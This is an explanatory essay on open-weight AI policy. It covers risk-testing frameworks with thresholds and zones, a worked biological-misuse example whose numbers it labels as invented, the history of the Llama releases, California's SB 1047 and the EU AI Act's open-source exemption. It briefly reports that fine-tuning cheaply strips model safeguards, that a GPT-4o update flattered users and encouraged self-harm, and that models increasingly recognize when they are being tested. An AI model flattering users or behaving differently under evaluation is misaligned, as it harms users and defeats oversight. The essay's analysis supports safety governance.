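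Asawa and Gonzalez called for well-funded public-interest institutions that could train researchers, advise governments and perhaps give trusted scientists secure white-box access. They compared this to medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators and outside researchers help to judge them. Seger and colleagues had made a similar proposal in 2023, but Asawa and Gonzalez also wanted the institutions to do their own frontier research.

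Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, had commented on a draft of Asawa and Gonzalez's essay, so the two essays are not independent. He accepted that advanced AI could enable biological weapons and other catastrophes, but wrote that "Safety is error correction" and that this requires many capable people who can challenge a system and find its mistakes. He proposed a "research commons" with enough computing power for scientists to work at the frontier without joining a private company. He conceded that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories, and did not say whether it should publish the weights of a model that turned out to be dangerous.

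## The case for testing first and restricting only on evidence

In July 2024, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence about the most capable models and keep the option of restricting some later. Supporters of this approach would leave existing open models alone and have developers test new ones before release. A developer would hold back the weights only if the tests showed that the model exceeded a level of danger set in advance.

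The idea has attracted people who started from different positions. Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw signs that the debate was becoming less polarized, as more of the large AI companies published some models and withheld others according to their properties. Elizabeth Seger, whose 2023 paper argued for withholding some weights, said in Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI* that open release does more good than harm in the vast majority of cases.

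### From hazard to decision

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in detail in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models and so has a commercial interest in a procedure that lets it keep publishing them.

The developer first chooses a hazard narrow enough to test. "Biology" is too broad, as Özcan and colleagues show by comparing two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies looked mainly at specialized tools, such as those for designing proteins, while RAND looked at general-purpose language models and was much more alarmed. A test designed for one of these technologies would reveal little about the other.

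The developer also has to decide which misusers it is worried about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (Zhang, 2026) lists six things to specify before testing: the misuser's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to a medical trial, where researchers commit to an analysis plan before seeing the results. Tse and colleagues add that misusers can help one another, since people with no technical skill can download a copy of the model that a well-funded team has altered.

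Next, the developer picks an indicator it can measure and sets thresholds for it. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They would set lower thresholds for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can monitor them. The right threshold also depends on society's defences. If every company that sells synthetic DNA screened its orders, a model with the same biological skills would be less dangerous.

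Testers have to treat the model as a determined misuser would. Counting how often the original version refuses dangerous requests shows only the minimum it might do, so they should also fine-tune it, edit its weights and merge it with other models. They should then determine the marginal risk by comparing the results with what closed models, existing open models and other tools already offer.

Tse and colleagues put a model in a green zone if its risk is broadly acceptable even after such changes, and the developer then publishes the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer limits access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

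Monitoring continues after publication, although the developer can no longer see most use of the model. The developer can still examine altered copies on public websites, look for patterns of abuse on similar closed models and exchange warnings with other developers. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, society has to rely on defences outside the model.

### A worked example

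Suppose a developer fears that its new model could help someone with basic laboratory training but no experience with viruses grow a dangerous virus. The numbers in this example are invented. The developer chooses a set of questions about why laboratory procedures fail. Human virologists average 60% on them. Before testing the model, the developer sets a yellow line at 45% and a red line at 60%.

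| Version tested | Correct answers (invented) |
|---|---|
| New model as the developer would publish it | 10% |
| New model with its refusals trained away | 40% |
| The same, also fine-tuned on biology papers | 48% |
| The same, also connected to a search tool | 52% |
| Best existing open model after all these changes | 40% |

The 10% score is almost irrelevant, because someone misusing the model would modify it first. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The relevant score is 52%, which is past the yellow line and 12 points above that of the best existing open model. The developer therefore keeps the weights private for now and lets vetted biosecurity researchers study the model.

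It might then train a new version without the most dangerous biology texts, which is one of the more promising safeguards. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) described work by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, who found that such filtering improved tamper resistance about tenfold over methods applied after training. But the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper that contained the answer. In the example, filtering might cut the fine-tuned score from 48% to 30%, but the score with a search tool only from 52% to 46%, so the model would still be in the yellow zone.

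The decision might be different if the best existing open model already scored 51%, because releasing a new one would then add very little. But four successive releases could each add three points and take open models from 40% to 52%, even though none looked dangerous compared with the one before. Tse and colleagues recognize this problem and ask developers to review their thresholds as capabilities accumulate.

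The test cannot show that 45% was the right place for the yellow line. The original model would have passed if the line had been at 55%. A model that can answer questions about failed experiments may also still be unable to help a novice succeed in a laboratory. Developers can run trials that measure how much a model helps people perform a task, but they still have to judge how much help is too much.

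### Widening access in steps

Staged release and structured access give a developer alternatives to publishing or shelving a model in the yellow zone. NTIA considered requiring them, with rules on who could run a model, fine-tune it or build products on it. A government agency could also review a model's licence before the developer published the weights.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before the company widened access and opened an API. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes partly from Z.AI and omits the partners' findings. It suggests a change in practice, since Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, including Z.AI's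 GLM-4.5.

A developer could also publish most of a model and keep a few layers on its own servers. Users would then need the developer's cooperation to run the model. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers might reconstruct the missing layers, and that sending data back and forth makes the model slower.

### Who should do what

No developer can set credible thresholds for the whole industry. Özcan and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Binary* that Anthropic considered its closed Opus 4 model a potentially serious chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risk, while DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. This shows how one company can publish a model of roughly the kind that another considers too dangerous. The benchmarks did not measure the dangers Anthropic had tested for, however, so they do not prove that DeepSeek's model was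 equally risky.

Özcan and colleagues therefore divide the work among several groups. Developers would build safeguards and plan staged releases, with support from funders and open-source communities. For the most capable models, developers might offer downloads only to verified researchers, as some medical databases do, or let people experiment in a secure environment without access to the weights. AI safety institutes and outside specialists would develop the thresholds and test methods. Governments would enforce the rules, track incidents and strengthen defences, for example by tightening controls on laboratory equipment and materials.

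This scheme groups the websites that host models with the developers, as part of the infrastructure for distributing AI. Tse and colleagues give hosts a larger role because, after a model is published, hosts are among the few organizations that can still check users' identities or remove altered copies. But restrictions on the original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version, and hosts have trouble finding every model that breaks their rules.

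Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel's *Can open weight models ever be safe* calls for shared standards so that developers and policymakers know when openness is justified. Until such standards exist, a careful developer may lose users to a less careful one without making anyone safer.

### Rules designed for open models

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, thinks that open models will probably need somewhat different safety frameworks, because current ones evolved for closed models, which their developers can still correct after release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI could not have recalled its open model gpt-oss-120b in the same way.

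In his 2025 talk, Casper said that the best safeguards applied after training withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. He also reported finding about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had modified to remove safeguards.

Developers have been slow to adapt their tests. Of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues examined, only gpt-oss had a published assessment of what it could do after hostile modification. Other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but outsiders could not judge the results.

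Tse and colleagues' work shows where a separate framework for open-weight models would differ. An earlier framework for AI in general, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, handled yellow-zone models by checking users' identities, filtering their requests and overseeing deployment. A developer loses all these controls when it publishes the weights. The separate framework can cover the same hazards, but it needs different tests, different thresholds and a different way of treating borderline models.

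The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* similarly warns the EU against simply applying its arguments for open-source software to AI models.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Supporters of restriction object that the decisive evidence may appear only after an irreversible release. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." After extensive testing, Anthropic still could not rule out that its Opus 4.6 model could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Models are also getting better at recognizing when someone is testing them.

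Supporters of testing can reply that their procedure gathers evidence before release. In worst-case tests, testers look for abilities that ordinary use would not reveal, and lower thresholds allow for abilities they miss. Staged release adds evidence from real users while the developer can still withdraw access. But someone determined to misuse the model might wait for the weights, and later techniques may get more out of a published model than anyone could at the time of testing.

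The objection therefore defeats any policy that waits for actual harm. It is weaker against a policy with demanding tests and wide safety margins, but as those margins grow, the policy withholds more models and becomes harder to distinguish from the restrictive position.

### The cost of testing

Advocates of openness worry that testing duties would fall hardest on small and non-profit developers. Casper and colleagues say that testing every possible modification would take too much computing power. Even one kind of fine-tuning attack varies with the data, the number of steps and the size of each adjustment. A biology test may also require specialists whom a volunteer project can't afford, whereas a large company can spread these costs over many customers. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* warned more generally against regulation that is worse than the problem it is meant to solve.

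Testing requirements can depend on a model's capability. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that surpass the best closed models, and only simplified evaluation for those well below that level. Few small developers can afford to train a model near that level from scratch. Public safety institutes could run the expensive tests for the few that do, and researchers have begun to publish shared testing tools.

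A small group can fine-tune someone else's powerful model cheaply, so a developer's budget is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. Its good intentions are a poor guide too. Under the proposal in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a system that its developer describes as educational would still face stricter conditions if its capabilities warranted them. Governments will probably have to pay for some of the testing if they want non-profits to keep publishing capable models under such rules.

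### The burden of proof

The restrictive position and the testing position differ most when test results are inconclusive. Suppose the developer in the example had found a worst-case score of 43%, plus or minus five points, and its yellow line was 45%. Under NTIA's approach, the government would need evidence of danger before restricting the model, so the developer could publish. Anderljung and colleagues would hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until someone had shown they could be deployed safely.

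*Beyond the Binary* is closer to the restrictive position than its title suggests. Özcan and colleagues conclude that "if a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all," and they would allow the release of advanced models only with credible evidence that developers can mitigate the risks. They do not ask developers to withdraw existing models.

For Tse and colleagues, what a developer must do before release depends on the model's zone. A developer can publish a green-zone model with ordinary documentation and follow-up, but must take additional precautions before publishing a yellow-zone model. They accept that risk estimates are less certain for open models and want decisions to reflect this, but they do not specify how much uncertainty should stop a release.

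## Llama and California's SB 1047, 2023–2024

Meta's releases made the argument over open weights public. OpenAI and Google let people use their large language models only through an API, while Meta distributed the weights of its Llama models, first to researchers and later to the public. Protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office in 2023. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of very large models partly responsible for what other people did with modified copies.

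### The leak of the first LLaMA model

Meta offered the first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days someone leaked it on BitTorrent. Guzman (2023) reported that Meta intended to continue its open research, and that supporters of such research expected the leak to push AI developers to establish safeguards.

On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of a subcommittee on technology and law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called Llama's spread predictable and complained that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk beforehand.

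The senators accepted that openness let outsiders find and fix vulnerabilities, do research that closed systems made difficult, and help to stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they thought that, at least for now, a developer could respond to abuse more effectively if it kept control of the model.

The senators' evidence was about everyday crime. ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a son in need of money, but LLaMA wrote it. People had also used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. The comparison with ChatGPT is good evidence that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but poor evidence of how much harm the leak added. Anyone can write a begging note without AI, and the senators acknowledged that people had already used ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud.

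They also asked Meta whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment instead of downloads, and whether it had rules for withholding models above a certain capability level. These two ideas, structured access and capability thresholds, later became standard proposals among people who wanted to restrict some open models. VentureBeat reported that experts saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI, and that Meta responded by reaffirming its "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI".

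### Llama 2 and the San Francisco protest

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, this time without limiting it to approved researchers. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasted this with OpenAI, which had once published its models but had come to consider this "just not wise".

On 29 September protesters gathered outside Meta's office on Howard Street. According to the press notice in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), they demanded that Meta stop publishing its models' weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". They argued that anyone with the weights could remove the safety measures, and that Meta's future models would have more dangerous capabilities. They also wanted Meta to take responsibility for harm its models caused.

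The organizer, Holly Elmore, is associated with PauseAI, but the notice described the protesters only as "concerned citizens", so the demand is not evidence of PauseAI's own policy. It was also simpler than what most safety researchers were proposing, because it set no threshold of danger below which Meta could keep publishing model weights.

The organizers' announcement called Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe", which drew criticism from within the safety movement. One reader objected that these models were far less dangerous than the systems most AI safety people worried about, and advised the organizers to protest Meta's policy for future models rather than its past releases. Seger and colleagues drew the same distinction that year.

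About a month after the protest, people from EleutherAI and CDT signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which took the opposite view. *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*, an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by beSpacific, reported both the protesters' fears and the view that only an open approach to AI can ensure trust. The two sides were partly talking about different models. People could benefit from scrutiny of Llama 2 immediately, while the catastrophe the protesters feared depended on what Meta would publish later.

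### Llama 3.1 and Zuckerberg's essay

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying essay (excerpted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*) that open-source AI would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" and would help society deploy the technology more evenly and safely.

EleutherAI and Jeremy Howard had made much the same argument about power from concern about AI risk, and Seger and colleagues had disputed it.

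Zuckerberg also had commercial reasons for supporting open-source AI. He called Apple's "constrained" platform a "major reason" for his support, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*, and said that Meta's models had to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard. Because Meta's policy rested partly on its commercial strategy, it could change with that strategy. A year later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to* that Zuckerberg was warning that the risks of superintelligence might require more caution about what Meta released.

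### Who wanted SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three advocacy groups as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The fund's sister organization, the Center for AI Safety, had published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The opponents the committee listed were trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

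The bill would have made developers of "covered models" responsible for preventing mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and other harms of similar gravity. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training, test the model, and withhold it if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill would not have banned open weights or required a licence.

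This resembled the position of those who wanted testing first, but the bill measured marginal risk differently. The test in the February text was whether a harm would be much harder to cause without access to a covered model. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models. A developer therefore could not defend a release by pointing out that an equally dangerous covered model was already online, although NTIA's idea of marginal risk would have taken that model into account.

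### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that figure as a starting point. The bill also covered any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks, regardless of how much computing power its developer had used.

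The performance test was a serious problem for open developers. Because training methods improve, a small company or a university might eventually have trained a model that matched the performance of a very large 2024 model and come under the same rules. An April version of the bill kept a performance test but tied it more explicitly to the standard of 2024.

By June the bill had replaced this test with a cost threshold. It now covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The committee estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, and described the models the bill targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". On that estimate, the bill would not have covered any Llama model Meta had published by then.

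A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Orrick (2024) described this rule in July, before the final text added a cost threshold of $10 million. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million, so the operations threshold would have been harder to reach than the cost threshold unless computing became much cheaper.

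### The duty to shut a model down

In the February text, a developer had to be able to shut down a covered model before starting to train it. The duty ended if the developer could certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability even after other people had modified the model. Without that certificate, a developer that released its weights might have been unable to comply. "Full shutdown" included all copies and derivatives on machines in the possession of "a person", which a court could have read to include a stranger's laptop as well as the developer's own machines.

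According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, supporters of open-source models objected that only closed developers could comply with the shutdown requirement. An amendment in June exempted models obtained under a licence that the developer did not grant case by case, which covered most open-weight releases. The final text instead limited the requirement to training and to the models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The committee said open-source users could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch.

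The amendment made it possible for developers to meet the duty, but excluded the copies that would be hardest to stop. For open models, the bill's protection then depended almost entirely on what developers did before release.

### Who answered for a modified model

Under the February text, a copy of a model counted as a "derivative" of the original no matter how much anyone changed it. Only a model trained entirely independently did not count. The original developer had to take reasonable steps to stop people from using its model, or any derivative, to cause one of the listed harms. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

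Responsibility for a fine-tuned model passed to whoever did the additional training only if that training reached the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Otherwise, the original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety, even against fine-tuning that used almost a third as much computing power as the original training. The Assembly committee doubted that this was possible. It cited leaked and perhaps unreliable figures that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's own statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. If both figures are right, the original training used about 65 million times as much text as it takes to begin changing the model's behaviour.

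The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) reduced the burden on developers by changing the standard of conduct. The June version required them to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version required them to take "reasonable care", and a court would compare their precautions with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

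| | February 2024 | June 2024, committee's proposed text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Shutdown | All copies in "a person's" possession | Derivatives only if the developer controls them | Models and derivatives only if the developer controls them |
| Responsibility passes to the modifier | Never, short of independent training | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
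| Maximum first civil penalty | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | Same as February | 10% of computing cost, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

### A stranger modifies the model

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model and publishes the weights in 2026. A stranger spends $20,000 training away its refusals and adding biological data. Somebody uses the result to make a weapon that kills many people. (The figures are invented.)

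Under the February text, the stranger's version is a derivative, and the main duties remain with the company. The company is not automatically liable for the deaths. If it certified the model as safe, its liability depends on whether the certification was reasonable. It was not reasonable if the company ignored a danger that another developer of a comparable model had already identified. If the company did not certify the model, its liability depends on whether its safeguards were reasonable and whether it should have released the model at all. It could face damages and a civil penalty of up to $15 million, calculated from its computing costs alone. A court could also order it to delete the weights, but this would not affect copies other people held.

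Under the final text, the stranger is still far below the threshold for being a developer and has no duties under the bill, though ordinary criminal law applies. California's attorney general would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care. Releasing the model without testing what fine-tuning could do to it would be strong evidence of that, because the safety protocol has to cover such modifications. The maximum penalty is again $15 million, plus damages. A company that had tested thoroughly and found nothing alarming would have a good defence, even after a catastrophe.

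The amendments therefore made little difference to who was responsible for cheap tampering, the kind of misuse that most worried supporters of restriction. They mattered more for expensive modifications. If a stranger had spent $40 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a model, the original company would still have been responsible for the new version under the February text, but under the final text the stranger would have become its developer.

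The final text also apparently contained a drafting mistake. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10^25 operations but cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the stranger's $20,000 version was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, so the company could have argued that its duties did not extend to it. The attorney general could have replied that the original model had "materially enabled" the harm, which was enough under the bill. The commentator thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, assumed the sensible reading, that a fine-tuned copy remains a derivative until it crosses the threshold for a new model.

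### What open developers still had to fear

After these changes, a volunteer group that fine-tuned a large model on an ordinary budget had no duties under the bill, and few such groups could afford to train a covered model. The bill could still hurt them indirectly, because they depended on companies such as Meta to publish strong models, and those companies might have stopped if publishing made them responsible for modifications they could neither prevent nor observe. A closed developer could meet the same duty more easily because it could monitor its users and withdraw the model. *What policy makers need to know about AI* objected to regulating release on similar grounds that year. Supporters of restriction would say that the burden was heavier for open models because they were more dangerous.

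The bill did include some protection against concentrated power. It proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and reserved a seat for the open-source community on a new Board of Frontier Models. The February text also required developers that sold access to covered models to publish their prices and avoid unlawful discrimination among customers. That requirement would have affected closed developers most directly, but it is not in the final text.

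### Passage and veto

The California Legislature amended the bill ten times. According to Fortune (2024), Wiener made some of the last changes in response to criticism from the technology industry but said he had not conceded every point. He called the result a "reasonable, light-touch bill". The Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate the next day.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, and Foley & Lardner (2024) attributed his decision to concerns about which models it covered. The Assembly committee had already admitted that the compute threshold might be wrong in either direction, since a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of a catastrophe and models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The final text let a state agency revise the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could lower the minimum training cost of $100 million.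 That minimum exempted small developers, but it would also have exempted a model that cost $20 million to train, however dangerous it was.

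## The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act set its threshold at a tenth of the figure in California's SB 1047. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed the California bill. The Act imposes duties on "providers", meaning developers who offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. It exempts providers of less powerful open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not providers of the most powerful ones.

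### What the exemption covers

The Act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them. In *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), Open Future, a European group that campaigns for open access to knowledge, gives ChatGPT as an example of a system and GPT-4 as an example of a model. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to transparency duties, as chatbots are. Kazeeva notes in *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026) that Article 2(12) does not define open-source systems precisely.

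*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, gives every model provider four main duties. A provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

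According to the recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, a licence still counts as free and open-source if it requires users to credit the developer or share their versions on similar terms. A developer loses the exemption by charging for the model or making money from it in certain other ways, but uploading it to a public website such as Hugging Face does not count as making money. They also explain that the copyright duties remain because published weights reveal little about the training data.

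A model can qualify for the Act's open-source exemption without meeting the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition of open-source AI. A model's licence can disqualify it even if its weights are free to download.

Article 51 creates a separate category for models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold based on criteria such as the number of parameters and business users. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns that open-source models in this category get no exemptions.

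| Duty | Open-source model below the line | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
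| Cooperation with the authorities | Applies | Applies |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | None | Applies |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | None | Applies |
| Reporting of serious incidents | None | Applies |
| Cybersecurity for the model | None | Applies |

A chart of these duties in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) omits the Article 54(6) exemption from appointing a representative.

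The safety duties at the bottom of the table do not apply to closed models below the line either, so the exemption does not excuse any open model from a safety test that a comparable closed model must undergo. The position of the line matters much more than the exemption for the dispute about dangerous releases.

### One model on each side of the line

Suppose a non-profit in Lisbon trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens and publishes it under a standard open-source licence. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly a twentieth of the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The non-profit needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. It does not have to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If the model turned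 out to be unusually capable, the Commission could classify it as posing systemic risk, but other people would already have the weights.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so a company that does this has every duty in the table, even if it chooses the same licence. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. According to Recital 112, notification is especially important for models that developers plan to release as open source, because compliance may be harder after release. Supporters of restriction had likewise argued that release is irreversible.

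The company may still publish the weights if it has assessed and reduced the risks. It can test the model before release, but afterwards it will learn of many serious incidents only if somebody reports them. SB 1047 would not have covered this model because its threshold was higher.

### The campaign for an exemption

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no rules specific to general-purpose models. The EU's member states and the European Parliament moved to include these models as language models improved. In early 2023, members of the Parliament drafted an exemption for open-source AI, but it did not cover general-purpose models.

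Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023) records that on 14 April eight organizations asked the rapporteurs to delete the exclusion. The eight included Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes large training datasets. They accepted that open systems in commercial or high-risk use should follow the rules.

LAION made a broader case two weeks later in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*. It argued that treating every foundation model (the Parliament's term for large, adaptable models) as high-risk could make open ones impossible to develop in Europe and leave the continent dependent on a few foreign companies. LAION asked for exemptions from rules meant for closed services, duties in proportion to risk, and public supercomputers. It wanted researchers to test the highest-risk systems on those computers under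 strict security, so it didn't see openness as a substitute for testing.

The Parliament was not persuaded, and the position it adopted in June exempted open-source components but not foundation models. In July six organizations (Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future) replied with *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. It explained that volunteers could not comply because a quality management system needs dedicated staff and a group that borrows computing power cannot measure the energy it uses. The Parliament also wanted developers to keep documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as a volunteer group with no legal entity to keep such records.

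The six asked for a partial exemption. All foundation models would have to meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment, but heavier duties would apply only to models that developers deployed commercially or that exceeded a threshold set by a new AI Office. They also asked legislators to protect research, including limited public demonstrations.

In September LAION went further than this joint paper. In its *Recommendations to the EU Parliament regarding the EU AI Act*, it asked for rules that "distinctly" favoured open models and focused on applications built with them. Supporters of the recommendations included Yann LeCun of Meta and the board of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

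### The case for covering open models

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems however developers released them. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), published in July, proposed a definition that expressly included open-source software. FLI also wanted an outside body to certify these systems before deployment, and "know your customer" checks throughout a system's life. A provider that found a customer misusing the system would have to ask for changes, restrict access, or withdraw it.

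FLI did not ask for a ban on open weights, and it justified the burden by arguing that the providers were among the world's richest companies. But a developer whose model anyone can download has no customer list and cannot withdraw access. Brakel and Uuk did not propose a separate version of the checks for open models. Read strictly, their rule would have made it impossible to publish the weights of any general-purpose model, even one less capable than those FLI worried about most.

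The Future Society, a non-profit that also advised the United States in NTIA's 2024 consultation, proposed a narrower approach. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) divided the field into three tiers, with the heaviest duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, lighter ones for other general-purpose models, and the lightest for generative AI systems built on them. It counted about 10 providers in the top tier, about 14 in the middle (including six of the same companies) and more than 400 in the lowest. It suggested using training compute as an approximate measure until better ones were available. RCG, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, also wanted a compute threshold and asked that models above it comply regardless of their licence.

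Groups concerned with present harms also wanted general-purpose models covered. AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* had more than 50 signatories, and a Mozilla Foundation researcher was among its lead authors. The brief did not discuss open-source models separately.

By the end of the year, these camps had more in common than their public statements suggested. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM 2023) listed both FLI and Open Future among the groups that firmly supported requirements for foundation models. The two groups disagreed about which requirements a volunteer project should have to meet, and at what size.

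### The French, German and Italian paper

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy, the three largest EU countries, challenged the idea of legal requirements for foundation models. Their unpublished paper, reported in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, while the law would regulate AI systems and their uses. Developers would publish data sheets on their models, including the results of studies on bias, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

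This proposal would have eased requirements for closed models as much as for open ones. FLI suspected that the three governments wanted to protect the French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha. In *Protect the EU AI Act*, FLI replied that companies could ignore voluntary codes, and that data sheets written by developers were no substitute for independent testing. It also argued that companies building on a model could not fix flaws in its training data.

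Mozilla Foundation's *From gridlock to go ahead* proposed a compromise in which foundation models would have tiered, binding duties, but a small company or non-profit that released an advanced open model could apply for a waiver from some of them. The waiver would have depended on the type of developer, whereas the final exemption depends on the licence and the model.

Stanford CRFM also proposed two tiers, but wanted the higher one to depend on a model's impact on society, measured for example by its number of users or applications. It acknowledged that impact is harder to track for open models, and suggested that developers declare which models their products use. However, a measure based on use would classify a dangerous open model only after it had spread. Training compute is a cruder measure of danger, but developers know it before they release a model.

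### What each group got

Negotiators agreed on the rules for models in December 2023. France objected that the threshold for systemic risk was too low, but eventually gave way, according to Open Future's *AI Act and Open Source*. The Parliament approved the final text by 523 votes to 46.

| Group | Main requests in 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the joint paper | Basic duties for all models, heavier ones for some; protection for research | Two tiers and a research exemption, plus further relief for open models |
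| LAION | Exemptions from rules meant for closed services; public supercomputers | Partial exemption below the line; no supercomputers in the Act |
| Future of Life Institute | Coverage whatever the licence; customer checks; outside certification | Coverage, with equal duties above the line; no customer checks or required certification |
| The Future Society | Duties in tiers, with compute as a first measure | Largely adopted |
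| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct without initial sanctions | Binding duties, with a voluntary code as one way to comply |

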